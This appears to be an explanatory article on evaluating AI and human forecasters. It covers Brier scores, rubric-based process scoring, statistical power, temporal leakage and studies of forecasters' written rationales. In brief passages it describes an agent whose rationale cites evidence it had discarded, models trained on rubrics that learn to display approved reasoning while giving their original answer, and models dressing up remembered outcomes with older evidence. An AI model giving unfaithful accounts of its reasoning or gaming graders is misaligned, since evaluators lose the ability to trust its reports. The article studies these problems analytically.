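# Grading the Reasoning Behind AI Forecasts and Analyses, Not Only the Final Answers

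## Forecasts, reasoning traces and the two kinds of score

An AI forecaster, today usually a large language model (LLM) with a search tool, takes a question about the future and returns a probability. Before answering, it searches, reads, draws inferences and often writes down provisional estimates. An evaluator can grade the final probability once the outcome is known, or grade the work behind it, and the two grades may differ. Evaluators have the same choice when an AI system analyses evidence, for example to work out which of several explanations of an event is right, though the right answer may never be known.

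### One question from start to finish

One question on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, was whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 during the week of August 31, 2026. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave this question to DeepForecaster-PPO, a 35-billion-parameter model they had trained to forecast with a web search tool and a page-reading tool.

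The agent's early searches found a reported daily high of $189.33, which is above $188, so it put the probability of Yes at 0.98. In later searches, it found the time the market was created and the market's rules, which count only prices after that time. The high might have come too early. The agent also looked at the market price, which favoured No. It cut its probability to 0.58, then 0.47, and finally 0.45. The market resolved to No.

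The agent's *reasoning trace* is everything it produced before its final answer, including its searches and their results. A *step* is one inference or action in the trace, such as the search that found the $189.33 high or the inference that this high settles the matter. A *segment* is a run of steps between two stated beliefs, such as the run that took the agent from 0.98 to 0.58. In this system, the agent sets the boundaries between segments itself, by calling a "fold" tool when a line of inquiry seems exhausted. It writes a note with its current probability, the evidence so far, the searches it has made and those it still plans to make. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the original question and the note.

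The note also contains a *rationale*, the written explanation that a forecaster gives with a forecast. For human forecasters the rationale is usually all that a grader can read, since nobody keeps a log of what they looked at and dismissed. But a rationale can differ from the trace behind it. Chai and colleagues print part of another trace, on whether the food company Campbell's would report earnings above $0.39 a share. The agent finds a "whisper number" (an unofficial estimate) of $0.39, notices that the figures around it do not fit Campbell's, concludes that the page is probably old, and decides to discard it. Yet in the rationale for its forecast of 0.33, it lists the whisper number among the reasons to expect No. The slip is small, since most of the other evidence pointed the same way, but someone who read only the rationale could not catch it.

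### Scoring the answer

An *outcome score* depends on two things only: the final answer and what turned out to be true. For probabilities of yes-or-no events the usual choice is the *Brier score*,

$$b = (f - o)^2$$

where $f$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and evaluators average the score over many questions. Had the Airbnb agent stopped at its first belief, it would have scored $(0.98 - 0)^2 = 0.9604$, close to the worst possible score of 1. Its last recorded belief scores $(0.45 - 0)^2 = 0.2025$. (The forecast that an agent submits can differ a little from the last belief it records.) Someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25 on every question, so after all that correction the agent ended up only slightly ahead of a shrug.

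Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the main reason for using this formula, which is that it is strictly proper: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. The algebra is short. If the event has probability $p$ and the forecaster says $f$, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right is zero when $f = p$ and grows as $f$ moves away from $p$. The second term does not depend on the forecast, so even a perfect forecaster's expected score includes it. Plain distance from the truth, $|f - o|$, can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected distance of 0.42 if they report 0.7, but only 0.30 if they report 1.

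*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events given an 80% chance, for example, should happen about 80% of the time. On 126 Polymarket questions, Chai and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 put more than 0.8 on one side in 34% of cases and was right in 79% of those, which is somewhat overconfident. Market prices were above 0.8 for one side in 45% of cases and were right in 95% of those. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, so the Airbnb forecast alone is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated set can be uninformative, because a forecaster can achieve it by giving the long-run average for every question, which doesn't show which events are more likely.

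*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Researchers use it to test whether forecasters with better process scores also have better outcome scores. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation between process scores and Brier scores is the encouraging result.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans in outcome scores on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Experts consulted for the essay thought AIs were still worse than top superforecasters (people identified as unusually accurate in earlier tournaments) on questions about how one event would change the chances of another. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison on ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark of AI forecasting, uses human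 forecasts from a single round in 2024. That objection does not apply to the seasonal Metaculus Cup, where humans and AIs enter the same contest. An AI won the cup for the first time in September 2026, as Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

### Scoring the work

A *process score* grades the steps that led to an answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Evaluators can produce one in four ways, which differ considerably in what they require.

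| Way of scoring | Outcomes | Experts | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Not needed | To write the criteria, and to grade or to check an LLM judge | The trace or rationale |
| Comparison with a reference | Needed if the reference comes from hindsight | To build or check the reference | The trace or rationale |
| Statistics on stated beliefs | Needed only to tell whether revisions went towards the truth | Not needed | Probabilities stated at several points |
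| Interventions and internal readings | Not needed to see whether a belief moves | To design the changes | Repeated runs; for internal readings, the model's weights or activations |

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, each with a scale. A person or an *LLM judge* (a language model that scores another system's output) can apply it. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from atomic ones, which break quality down into yes-or-no items. Chai and colleagues' rubric is analytic. It has fifteen criteria under five headings (search, evidence, inference, probability and note-keeping), and the judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. One criterion is whether the agent checked that its evidence applies to the right time window. Another is whether the agent changed its probability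 in proportion to what it had newly learned.

A judge with these criteria might mark down the first Airbnb segment, where the agent moved to 0.98 based on a price without establishing whether it fell inside the window, and give good marks for the drop to 0.58. It could give both marks before the week was over. The judge is also instructed not to make its own forecast, which seems wise, because it could otherwise reward agents for agreeing with it. How useful the marks are depends on whether another judge would give the same ones.

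Comparison with a reference replaces general criteria with an answer key for the particular question. The evaluator lists what good reasoning should have covered and checks how much of it the trace contains. For forecasts, the key is typically a *hindsight reference*, a list or graph of the events that mattered, which someone builds once the outcome is known. A key for the Airbnb question would surely include the clause about market creation and the timing of the $189.33 high. The agent did find the clause, but late. A hindsight reference can penalize good reasoning, because what mattered in the end may have been impossible to see beforehand, or visible but unlikely to matter. A forecaster who rightly gave it little weight would lose marks. In analytic work, where the evidence is already available, an expert's worked answer can serve as the reference, which mostly avoids this problem.

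Statistics on stated beliefs use only the numbers, not the words. The Airbnb sequence is 0.98, 0.58, 0.47, 0.45, with changes of −0.40, −0.11 and −0.02. Once the outcome is known, each belief gets a Brier score (0.9604, 0.3364, 0.2209, 0.2025), and most of the improvement comes from the first revision. This method needs the fewest resources of the four and is the easiest to run on thousands of questions, but it doesn't assess the forecaster's reasons. *Premature commitment* means settling on an answer before weighing the available evidence, so that later evidence no longer changes it. It produces a flat line of probabilities, but so does a forecaster who got the probability right at the start and then found nothing new. *Belief revision* is a change in a stated probability or hypothesis in response to evidence or further reasoning. The size of a change doesn't show whether it followed from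 a discovery or a rumour.

All of these methods take the text of the trace, or the numbers in it, at face value. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a coherent trace need not be faithful, since agents can reach conclusions that their earlier steps do not support. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a written trace reflects what actually produced the answer. In the Airbnb trace, the agent mentions two things that pushed towards No, the clause in the rules and the market price. Reading the trace more carefully will not show which of them moved the forecast, but an experiment could. An experimenter can delete the clause from the search results, run the agent again and see whether its forecast still falls from 0.98. If it does, the clause probably did not have the effect that the trace attributes to it. Experimenters can also plant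 contrary evidence, or cut the trace short and make the agent answer at once. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also try to detect which answer it is heading for before it writes one down.

### From mathematics to forecasting

The contrast between process and outcome feedback for language models comes largely from work on mathematics. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on grade-school word problems, giving feedback either on the final answer or on each step. Both kinds led to about the same share of right answers, and feedback on answers took less labelling. To get the steps right as well, the researchers needed feedback on steps or a learned reward model that imitated it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, from 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to harder problems. They trained a model on human labels of individual steps, and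 it picked out correct solutions more reliably than a model trained on final answers alone. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between rubrics for final responses and rubrics for intermediate steps. They say the reason to grade steps is to detect "spurious reasoning", in which a model reaches a right answer by a flawed route.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought proposed building AI systems out of steps that humans can understand and supervising those steps directly. They argued that a system that learns from outcomes alone learns whatever raises the outcome measure, which can include gaming it. They also argued that outcomes arrive too late to learn from in some of the tasks where people most want help, such as long-range forecasting.

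Forecasting is an obvious place to apply this argument, but step labels are harder to validate there than in mathematics. A competent checker can establish whether a mathematical step follows from what came before. A chain of valid steps from true premises ends in a true answer, so someone who doubts the step labels can compare them with the final result. A forecasting step only makes an event look more or less likely, and a sound one can precede a miss. If Airbnb's shares had jumped on the last day of the window and touched $188, the agent's considered 0.45 would have scored 0.3025 and its careless 0.98 would have scored 0.0004, with no change to the trace. The same problem appears in real traces. Chai and colleagues examined 150 traces for errors, on 30 live questions, and found that the flawed ones ended on the right side about as often as the clean ones.

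## What outcomes can and cannot show about reasoning

Flawed traces ended on the right side about as often as clean ones. The flaws may have done little harm, or 30 questions may be too few to reveal it. The second explanation is hard to rule out because outcomes are a very noisy measure of reasoning. That noise is the main theoretical argument for process scores.

### The evidence in one outcome

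Suppose that when a sound forecaster says 90%, the event happens 90% of the time, and that when an unsound forecaster says 90%, it happens only 60% of the time. An evaluator sees a single 90% forecast and thinks it equally likely to have come from either one. If the event happens, the odds are 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1, that the forecaster is sound, so the evaluator's confidence that the forecaster is sound should rise only from 50% to 60%. If the event doesn't happen, the odds are 40 to 10, or 4 to 1, that the forecaster is unsound, and that confidence should fall to 20%. An evaluator who dismisses the forecaster after a miss therefore still has a one-in-five chance of rejecting a sound forecaster who was unlucky.

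For independent forecasts, these ratios multiply. Nine hits and one miss favour the sound forecaster by $1.5^9/4$, or about 9.6 to 1, while six hits and four misses favour the unsound one by about 22 to 1. Ten forecasts are this informative because the two hit rates are very far apart and the evaluator knows both in advance. Even strong evidence that a forecaster is unsound doesn't show whether the fault lies in the search, the inference or the final choice of a number.

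People tend to infer more about a decision from its outcome than the outcome supports. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition, on a scale from −3 to 3. The students knew that 8% of patients die from the operation. Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the two descriptions were otherwise the same. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692 participants, also found that outcomes influenced ratings. A grader who knows how a forecast turned out may well show the same bias when scoring its reasoning with a rubric, so that the process score partly duplicates the outcome score.

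### How many questions separate two forecasters

Let one forecaster state the true probability $p$ of each event and another state $p + d$, where the error $d$ can go either way. If $X$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the second forecaster's Brier score exceeds the first's by

$$(p + d - X)^2 - (p - X)^2 = d^2 + 2d(p - X).$$

The expected gap is $d^2$, as the earlier formula for the expected score implies. The last term averages zero but varies from question to question. The variance of $X$ is $p(1-p)$, so the variance of the gap is $4d^2p(1-p)$. Over $N$ independent questions, the standard error of the average gap (the typical size of its chance variation) is $2d\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The expected gap is therefore $z$ standard errors from zero when

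$$N = \frac{4z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

With $d = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, the expected gap is 0.01 and its standard deviation on one question is 0.1, ten times as large. It takes 400 questions for the expected gap to be two standard errors from zero. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, reaches the same number and calculates that the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of beating the perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

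The number of questions needed grows quickly as forecasters get closer in accuracy. An error of 0.05 instead of 0.1 raises it to 1,600. Outcomes are less noisy for events with probabilities near 0 or 1, so at $p = 0.9$ an error of 0.1 needs only 144 questions. Planning a test with 400 questions is on the low side, because the observed gap will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching two standard errors takes about 800 questions.

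Nobody knows the true probabilities, so evaluators compare two imperfect forecasters. MacKay shows that if their forecasts typically differ by $\delta$, the standard error of the gap between their average scores over $N$ questions is at most $\delta/\sqrt{N}$. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro on 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and they scored 0.1352 and 0.1386. If their forecasts typically differed by 0.1, the standard error could be as large as 0.0055, and the gap of 0.0034 would be no reason to prefer either. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup tournament by 0.002 and concludes, by the same standard, that he probably got lucky.

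Picking the best of many forecasters is even harder. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. The best contestants had nearly identical forecasts and scores, while a few of the many weaker ones had errors that happened to move their forecasts toward the actual outcomes. Aldous concedes that real contestants' errors are less independent than his simulated ones, but the top AI system on a long leaderboard probably still owes its place partly to luck.

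### When questions share a cause

Forecasting questions are often not independent, since one election or one war can settle dozens of them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey statistics. If questions come in clusters of $B$, and $\rho$ is the correlation within a cluster (here, of the score gaps), the variance of the average grows by a factor of

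$$1 + \rho(B - 1),$$

and the number of questions needed grows with it. With ten questions per cluster and $\rho = 0.2$, the 400 questions become 1,120. When the correlation is perfect, each cluster counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out, and the evaluator needs 400 clusters, or 4,000 questions. The 150 traces that Chai and colleagues examined came from 30 questions, so on average five traces shared each outcome. As evidence about accuracy, they may be worth little more than 30.

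If every question depends on the same event, adding questions soon stops helping. The formula implies that the effective number of questions cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 20 when $\rho$ is 0.05. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which more questions make the verdict worse. A hidden fair coin decides whether a long series of other coins will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. One forecaster always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and a calibrated forecaster, who can't know how the hidden coin landed, says 1/2. The paper uses a logarithmic score, but the Brier score gives the same ranking. The expected Brier scores are 0.222 for the bold forecaster who guessed right, 0.25 for the calibrated one and 0.333 for the other bold one. Averaged over both results of the hidden coin, each bold forecaster gets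 0.278, so the calibrated one is the best of the three. Yet it comes second whichever way the hidden coin lands, and a longer series makes that ranking more certain.

Paleka and colleagues give the real-world example of a system that forecasts American politics in 2025 from September 2024. It can estimate each probability under both possible election results and average them, or it can assume a winner and answer every question accordingly. The second approach commits prematurely, but when the guess is right, the system gets a better outcome score across the whole set of questions. A grader who reads the rationale could see that the system never considered the other result. To address the problem in outcome scores, Paleka and colleagues propose testing from several starting dates, so that the tests don't all depend on a single event.

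### Temporal leakage

Several hundred independent events take a long time to resolve, so researchers often *backtest* by asking a model about past events as though it were still some earlier date. This risks *temporal leakage*, in which the model has access to information from after that date. It may remember the answer from its training data or find it in a search, and can then get a good Brier score without forecasting anything.

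Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that a leak moves the forecast some fraction $w$ of the way from what it would have been without the leak to the actual outcome. The remaining error is $1-w$ times the original, so the Brier score is multiplied by $(1-w)^2$. Suppose a model without the leak would have given 0.4 to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to 1 makes it 0.7 and improves the score to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the outcome would bring.

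To measure the effect of leaks, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on the same filler text and news-style documents about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. In the worked example above, 0.01 was the entire expected advantage of a forecaster who knows every true probability over one who errs by 0.1, so one leaked article per question could hide that advantage.

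Detecting leaks in a finished backtest is difficult. The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the cutoffs, so memory could not have helped. Four of the five still looked contaminated, because models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff and the check doesn't separate that knowledge from a leak. With better comparisons, they found one sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. They found no significant leakage in five models whose scores had looked suspicious, though those tests could easily miss effects smaller than about 0.05.

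Search tools can also leak answers. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used Google's date filter to look for pages from before each of 393 Metaculus questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One of these pages was a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. On 93 questions with pages that revealed the answer, an open model scored 0.242 when it saw only pages without leaks and 0.108 when it saw the pages with the strongest leaks (lower is better). The score without leaks is about what a forecaster would get by answering 0.5 every time.

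Sometimes the question itself reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question has already resolved can deduce that the answer is no.

Reading a model's rationale can expose some cases where it already knew the result. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that splits a rationale into separate claims and traces each to a date, which flags forecasts that rely on facts from after the forecast date. It can't flag a memory that the model never mentions. A model that recalls the result and then assembles credible older evidence for it could do well on a rubric too. Using questions about events that haven't happened yet removes the problem for both outcome and rubric scores, but graders then have to wait for the outcomes.

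### The case against process scores

A process score can distinguish between forecasters on far fewer questions than outcomes can. Suppose the average difference between two forecasters' rubric scores is half the standard deviation of that difference from question to question. The average difference would then be two standard errors from zero after 16 questions, compared with 400 for the Brier scores in the worked example. (Similarly, in training, a reward for each segment can be less noisy than one reward for the final answer.) But the 16 questions would show only that the forecasters differ on the rubric. The one with the better score is the better forecaster only if the criteria track expected accuracy, meaning how accurate a way of working would be on average over many questions. If they don't, more data can make the evaluator more confident in a wrong ranking.

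Nobody has a complete list of the steps that make a forecast sound. Checking sources and looking up how often similar events happen plausibly belong on it, but only outcomes can show that they help. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) combines 60 scores of forecasters' explanations into one composite and checks it against their accuracy. A stricter test is whether such a composite predicts anything that past accuracy doesn't. Evaluators therefore still need the hundreds of resolved questions, but they can use them once to validate a rubric instead of again for every new system. This works only while the rubric's criteria remain linked to accuracy, and a new kind of forecaster might break that link.

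Training a model on the rubric might also stop the rubric from measuring reasoning. The model can learn to list counterarguments, cite a base rate and discuss its uncertainty, then give the probability it would have given anyway. People held accountable for their method have a related problem, because following the approved procedure is safe for them even when the situation calls for something else. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament, and found long-term benefits from holding people accountable for outcomes. The study tested people under particular guidelines, and better guidelines might have produced better results, but it is evidence against assuming that attention to process must improve forecasts.

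A rubric can also give a good method a low mark. The runner-up whom MacKay beat by 0.002 was his head of department, who had been submitting probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. A rubric that rewards independent research would give that method almost no credit, yet it outperformed nearly everyone who reasoned about the football themselves. The low mark is a mistake if the evaluator only needs accurate probabilities, but not if they want to know whether a system can add to the information already in market prices. Paleka and colleagues warn that an AI can appear to match the crowd by copying it.

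Outcomes are the only direct test of accuracy, and a polished rationale does not improve a Brier score. A forecaster can still outscore a better one by luck or by betting boldly on a cause that affects many of the questions, but this is less likely over a large set of independent questions whose answers have not leaked.

### When each score is the better guide

Outcome scores are the better guide for choosing between whole systems if the questions are live, numerous and mostly unrelated. An evaluator who cares about an error of 0.1 needs a few hundred separate events, while one who cares about an error of 0.03 needs more than 4,000. Baron and Hershey argue that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the judge knows little of what the decision maker knew. A customer who receives only a probability from a closed system is in that position, and has little besides the system's record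 to go on.

Process scores are more useful when outcomes are few, late or unavailable, as with a single high-stakes forecast or an analysis of a past event that will never be settled. They are also better suited to finding which part of a system needs repair. Before anyone relies on these scores, the criteria should have predicted accuracy on similar questions. The grader should see the information the forecaster had but not the outcome, and the forecaster should not have been trained to score well with that grader. For a question about 2040, graded with a rubric that has no track record, neither process scores nor outcome scores offer much guidance.

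## Studies of human forecasters' written explanations

To check a rubric against accuracy, researchers need hundreds of resolved questions with forecasters' written reasoning. Forecasting tournaments for people have produced these for more than a decade. One of the largest collections comes from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities for geopolitical events, such as the resumption of six-party talks with North Korea before 2014, and could add a rationale. Researchers have since tested whether readers can use such rationales to judge which forecasts and forecasters to trust.

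### Counting words

The early studies looked mostly at vocabulary. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, collected 55,099 explained forecasts from the public site Good Judgment Open. They ranked the 2,284 forecasters by Brier score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions each chose, and compared the writing of the top 500 with that of the bottom 500. The top group wrote longer explanations, quoted outside sources more often, and referred more to the past and less to the present and future. They also hedged more, typically with phrases like "it seems unlikely", while "it will be" was typical of the bottom group. A model given only the text identified a forecaster's group about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the groups were expanded to the top and bottom 1,000, which included nearly everyone.

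Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, started from a theory of good forecasting. They expected good forecasters to place each case in a *comparison class* of similar cases and ask how often the event happens in that class. One of the forecasting questions was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known such launch had been in 2017, which gives a starting point for estimating how often these launches happen.

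The researchers trained a classifier to detect comparison classes and used existing software to distinguish two kinds of complexity. *Dialectical* complexity weighs opposing considerations (more "howevers"), while *elaborative* complexity adds reasons for one conclusion (more "moreovers"). Top forecasters used more comparison classes and wrote with more dialectical complexity. Training and teamwork, which had improved accuracy in earlier experiments, increased both in people's rationales.

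The weakness of these methods is that they don't capture the meaning of the text. The comparison-class classifier, for example, relies on words such as "year", "last" and "average", which a forecaster can easily use without making any relevant comparison.

### Sixty patterns and one score

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, a team headed by Karvetski and Sheldon Huang replaced the word counts with an LLM judge. They defined sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and grouped them into six families. They predicted in advance whether each pattern would be associated with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither.

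| Family | Examples | Predicted link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and emotion | Simplification Bias, Extreme Confidence | Negative |
| Analytical reasoning | Statistical Reasoning, Scenario Reasoning | Almost all positive |
| Alignment and discipline | Forecast and Rationale Align, Timing | Mostly positive |
| Evidential sourcing | Authority Based, Teaming Agree | Positive |
| Integrative reasoning and framing | Dialectical Reasoning, Abstract Reasoning | Mixed |
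| Attitude and uncertainty | Actively Open Minded, Guessing | Mixed |

*Statistical Reasoning* means using past events or data to inform the forecast, such as by calculating a base rate. *Simplification Bias* means taking a simplistic view of a complicated situation. *Forecast and Rationale Align* means that the outcome described as most likely in the rationale should have the highest probability, and the uncertainty expressed in words should match the size of the forecast. For example, someone who writes "almost no chance" and then forecasts 40% does not meet this criterion.

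ACE contains 424,764 rationales, but many are useless for this purpose because forecasters could pick stock phrases from a menu. "Affirming prior forecast" alone appears more than 37,000 times. The team therefore kept only the first rationale that each forecaster wrote on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions, with a median length of 35 words. Given the question, the forecast and all sixty definitions, GPT-4o scored each rationale on every pattern as 0 (absent), 1 (partial or mixed evidence) or 2 (clearly present). The scoring cost about $400 in total.

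To turn these scores into a single number, the team used LASSO, a form of regression that discards predictors that contribute little. Let $y_i$ be the accuracy of forecast $i$ and $x_{ij}$ its score on pattern $j$. LASSO chooses weights $\beta_j$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|.$$

The first term is the average squared error of the prediction, as in ordinary regression. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. A pattern gets a nonzero weight only if this reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and the team chose it by testing different values on data they had set aside.

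They split the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four and predicted accuracy in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. A rationale's composite score is its predicted accuracy, calculated with weights that were fitted without the outcome of its question. Nineteen of the fifty patterns common enough to analyse kept a weight.

### What the markers predicted

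The team measured accuracy in two ways. For a single forecast, they took the Brier score of the median of the previous eleven people's forecasts and subtracted the forecaster's own Brier score, so a positive number means the forecaster was more accurate than that median. For a forecaster, they compared each person's Brier score with everyone else's on the same question and averaged the results over a season. The second measure covers 1,770 cases, where a case is one forecaster in one season with at least ten explained forecasts.

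The table gives the correlations with accuracy. (The rows for human ratings and for the later dataset come from comparisons described further on.)

| Rationales | Score | Per forecast | Per forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, main sample | Markers | .19 | .51 |
| ACE, main sample | Older text methods | .06 | .39 |
| ACE, rated by people | Markers | .23 | .50 |
| ACE, rated by people | Human ratings | .07 | .40 |
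| Later dataset | Markers | .16 | .46 |
| Later dataset | Human ratings | .19 | .33 |

A correlation of .19 is small, equivalent to the markers accounting for under 4% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts. Much of the rest is luck that no reading of a rationale could predict. Averaging over a season removes a lot of that luck, and the markers then account for about 26% of the variation. But that figure comes from people who each wrote at least ten rationales, so it doesn't mean that a forecaster can be judged well from the markers in one paragraph.

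Among the correlations for individual patterns that clearly differed from zero, more than 90% had the sign the team predicted. One exception was *Wallowing in Uncertainty*, or complaining that the situation is too complex to forecast. Forecasters who did this more were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of .12.

The weights in the composite are harder to interpret because the patterns overlap, so the weight on one depends on which others are included. For example, *Extreme Confidence* counts heavily against a forecast, while *Inevitable or Impossible*, which sounds much the same, counts in its favour.

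The markers were much more useful for identifying weak forecasts than for ranking good ones. When the team sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, the lowest group was less accurate than the crowd by 0.13 on average, and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. For forecasters, as opposed to individual forecasts, accuracy kept rising further up the scale, though it again rose most steeply at the bottom. Someone with many forecasts could reasonably use the markers to decide which to ignore, but not to find the best one.

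Temporal leakage could also explain these results, since GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015. To test this, the team applied the weights from ACE, without refitting, to 42,809 rationales from a later study whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Forecasters in that study gave ranges for quantities instead of probabilities for events, so the team had to reword five of the definitions. The correlations were .16 per forecast and .46 per forecaster, a little lower than in ACE. Leakage therefore can't be the main explanation. The result is also good evidence that the weights aren't specific to one tournament, although the later study had only 24 questions.

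### Markers and track records

An evaluator who knows how accurate a forecaster was last year may not need the rationales to predict the forecaster's overall accuracy this year. The team compared past accuracy with the markers in rationales across adjacent ACE seasons, using 990 cases in which a forecaster had enough data in both. Last season's accuracy correlated .70 with this season's, while the markers correlated .55, about the same as the average size of a forecaster's updates. For single forecasts, the markers correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy, at .16 versus .13 for past accuracy.

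The correlation of .55 probably slightly overstates how well the markers predict accuracy. In this comparison, the researchers multiplied each forecaster's accuracy by the share of questions they answered, and also included the number of questions as an input to the marker model. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how much people took part. The marker scores also came from rationales written during the season being predicted, while the prior accuracy data was a year old.

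The study compares the predictors one at a time, which leaves open how much the markers would add for someone who already has the track record. That depends on the correlation between the two predictors, $r$, which the study doesn't report. With both predictors in one regression, and all variables in standard units, the weight on the markers is

$$\frac{.55-.70\,r}{1-r^2}.$$

If $r$ were .5, adding the markers would raise the correlation with accuracy from .70 to about .74, but if $r$ were .79, they would add nothing. The markers' clearest practical use is for forecasters with no track record.

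The team also tried using the markers to improve a crowd forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on a question, kept the ten or twenty with the best scores, and checked whether their average or median was more accurate than that of all thirty. Selecting forecasts by their own marker scores did little for the median. This fits with accuracy levelling off at high marker scores, because the selection mostly removes bad forecasts, and the median already limits their effect. Selecting people by prior accuracy, or by their average marker score over the season, helped more. But the season average includes rationales written after the forecasts being selected, so nobody could have used that exact method at the time.

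### Human readers and length

In ACE's last season, forecasters on a parallel platform rated the usefulness of other people's rationales from 1 to 5. Their guide was CHAMPS KNOW, the tournament's training checklist, which covers topics such as comparison classes, searching for information and allowing for rare events. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* uses 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales with at least three raters each. A rationale's average rating correlated .07 with the accuracy of its forecast, compared with .23 for markers weighted using the first three seasons. Per forecaster, the correlations were .40 and .50, but with only 141 forecasters, that difference could be due to chance.

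Raters favoured longer rationales: their average rating correlated .62 with the square root of the word count (the square root makes each extra word count for less as a text grows). In the same sample, the square root of length had almost no relationship with accuracy (a correlation of −.03). Raters also favoured rationales full of verifiable facts, which are associated with accuracy, but they gave facts more credit than the accuracy data justify. Overall, they preferred roughly the right features but weighted them incorrectly. They also agreed with each other only modestly.

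This evidence against human readers is weaker than it looks. The LASSO weights were fitted to accuracy on 28,542 earlier rationales, while the raters gave a single overall impression of usefulness and good use of the checklist. People might have done much better if the researchers had asked them to score the fifty patterns separately and then fitted weights to those scores. Human ratings also did slightly but clearly better than the markers in the later dataset, where participants rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Those ratings correlated .19 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with .16 for the markers. They too were strongly related to length, at .53. The markers still did better when accuracy was compared per forecaster.

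### Did the model grade the reasoning or the forecast?

A more serious problem with the ACE comparison is that GPT-4o's prompt included the forecaster's probability, while the human raters saw only the rationale. GPT-4o's scores on some of the markers may therefore reflect the forecast itself.

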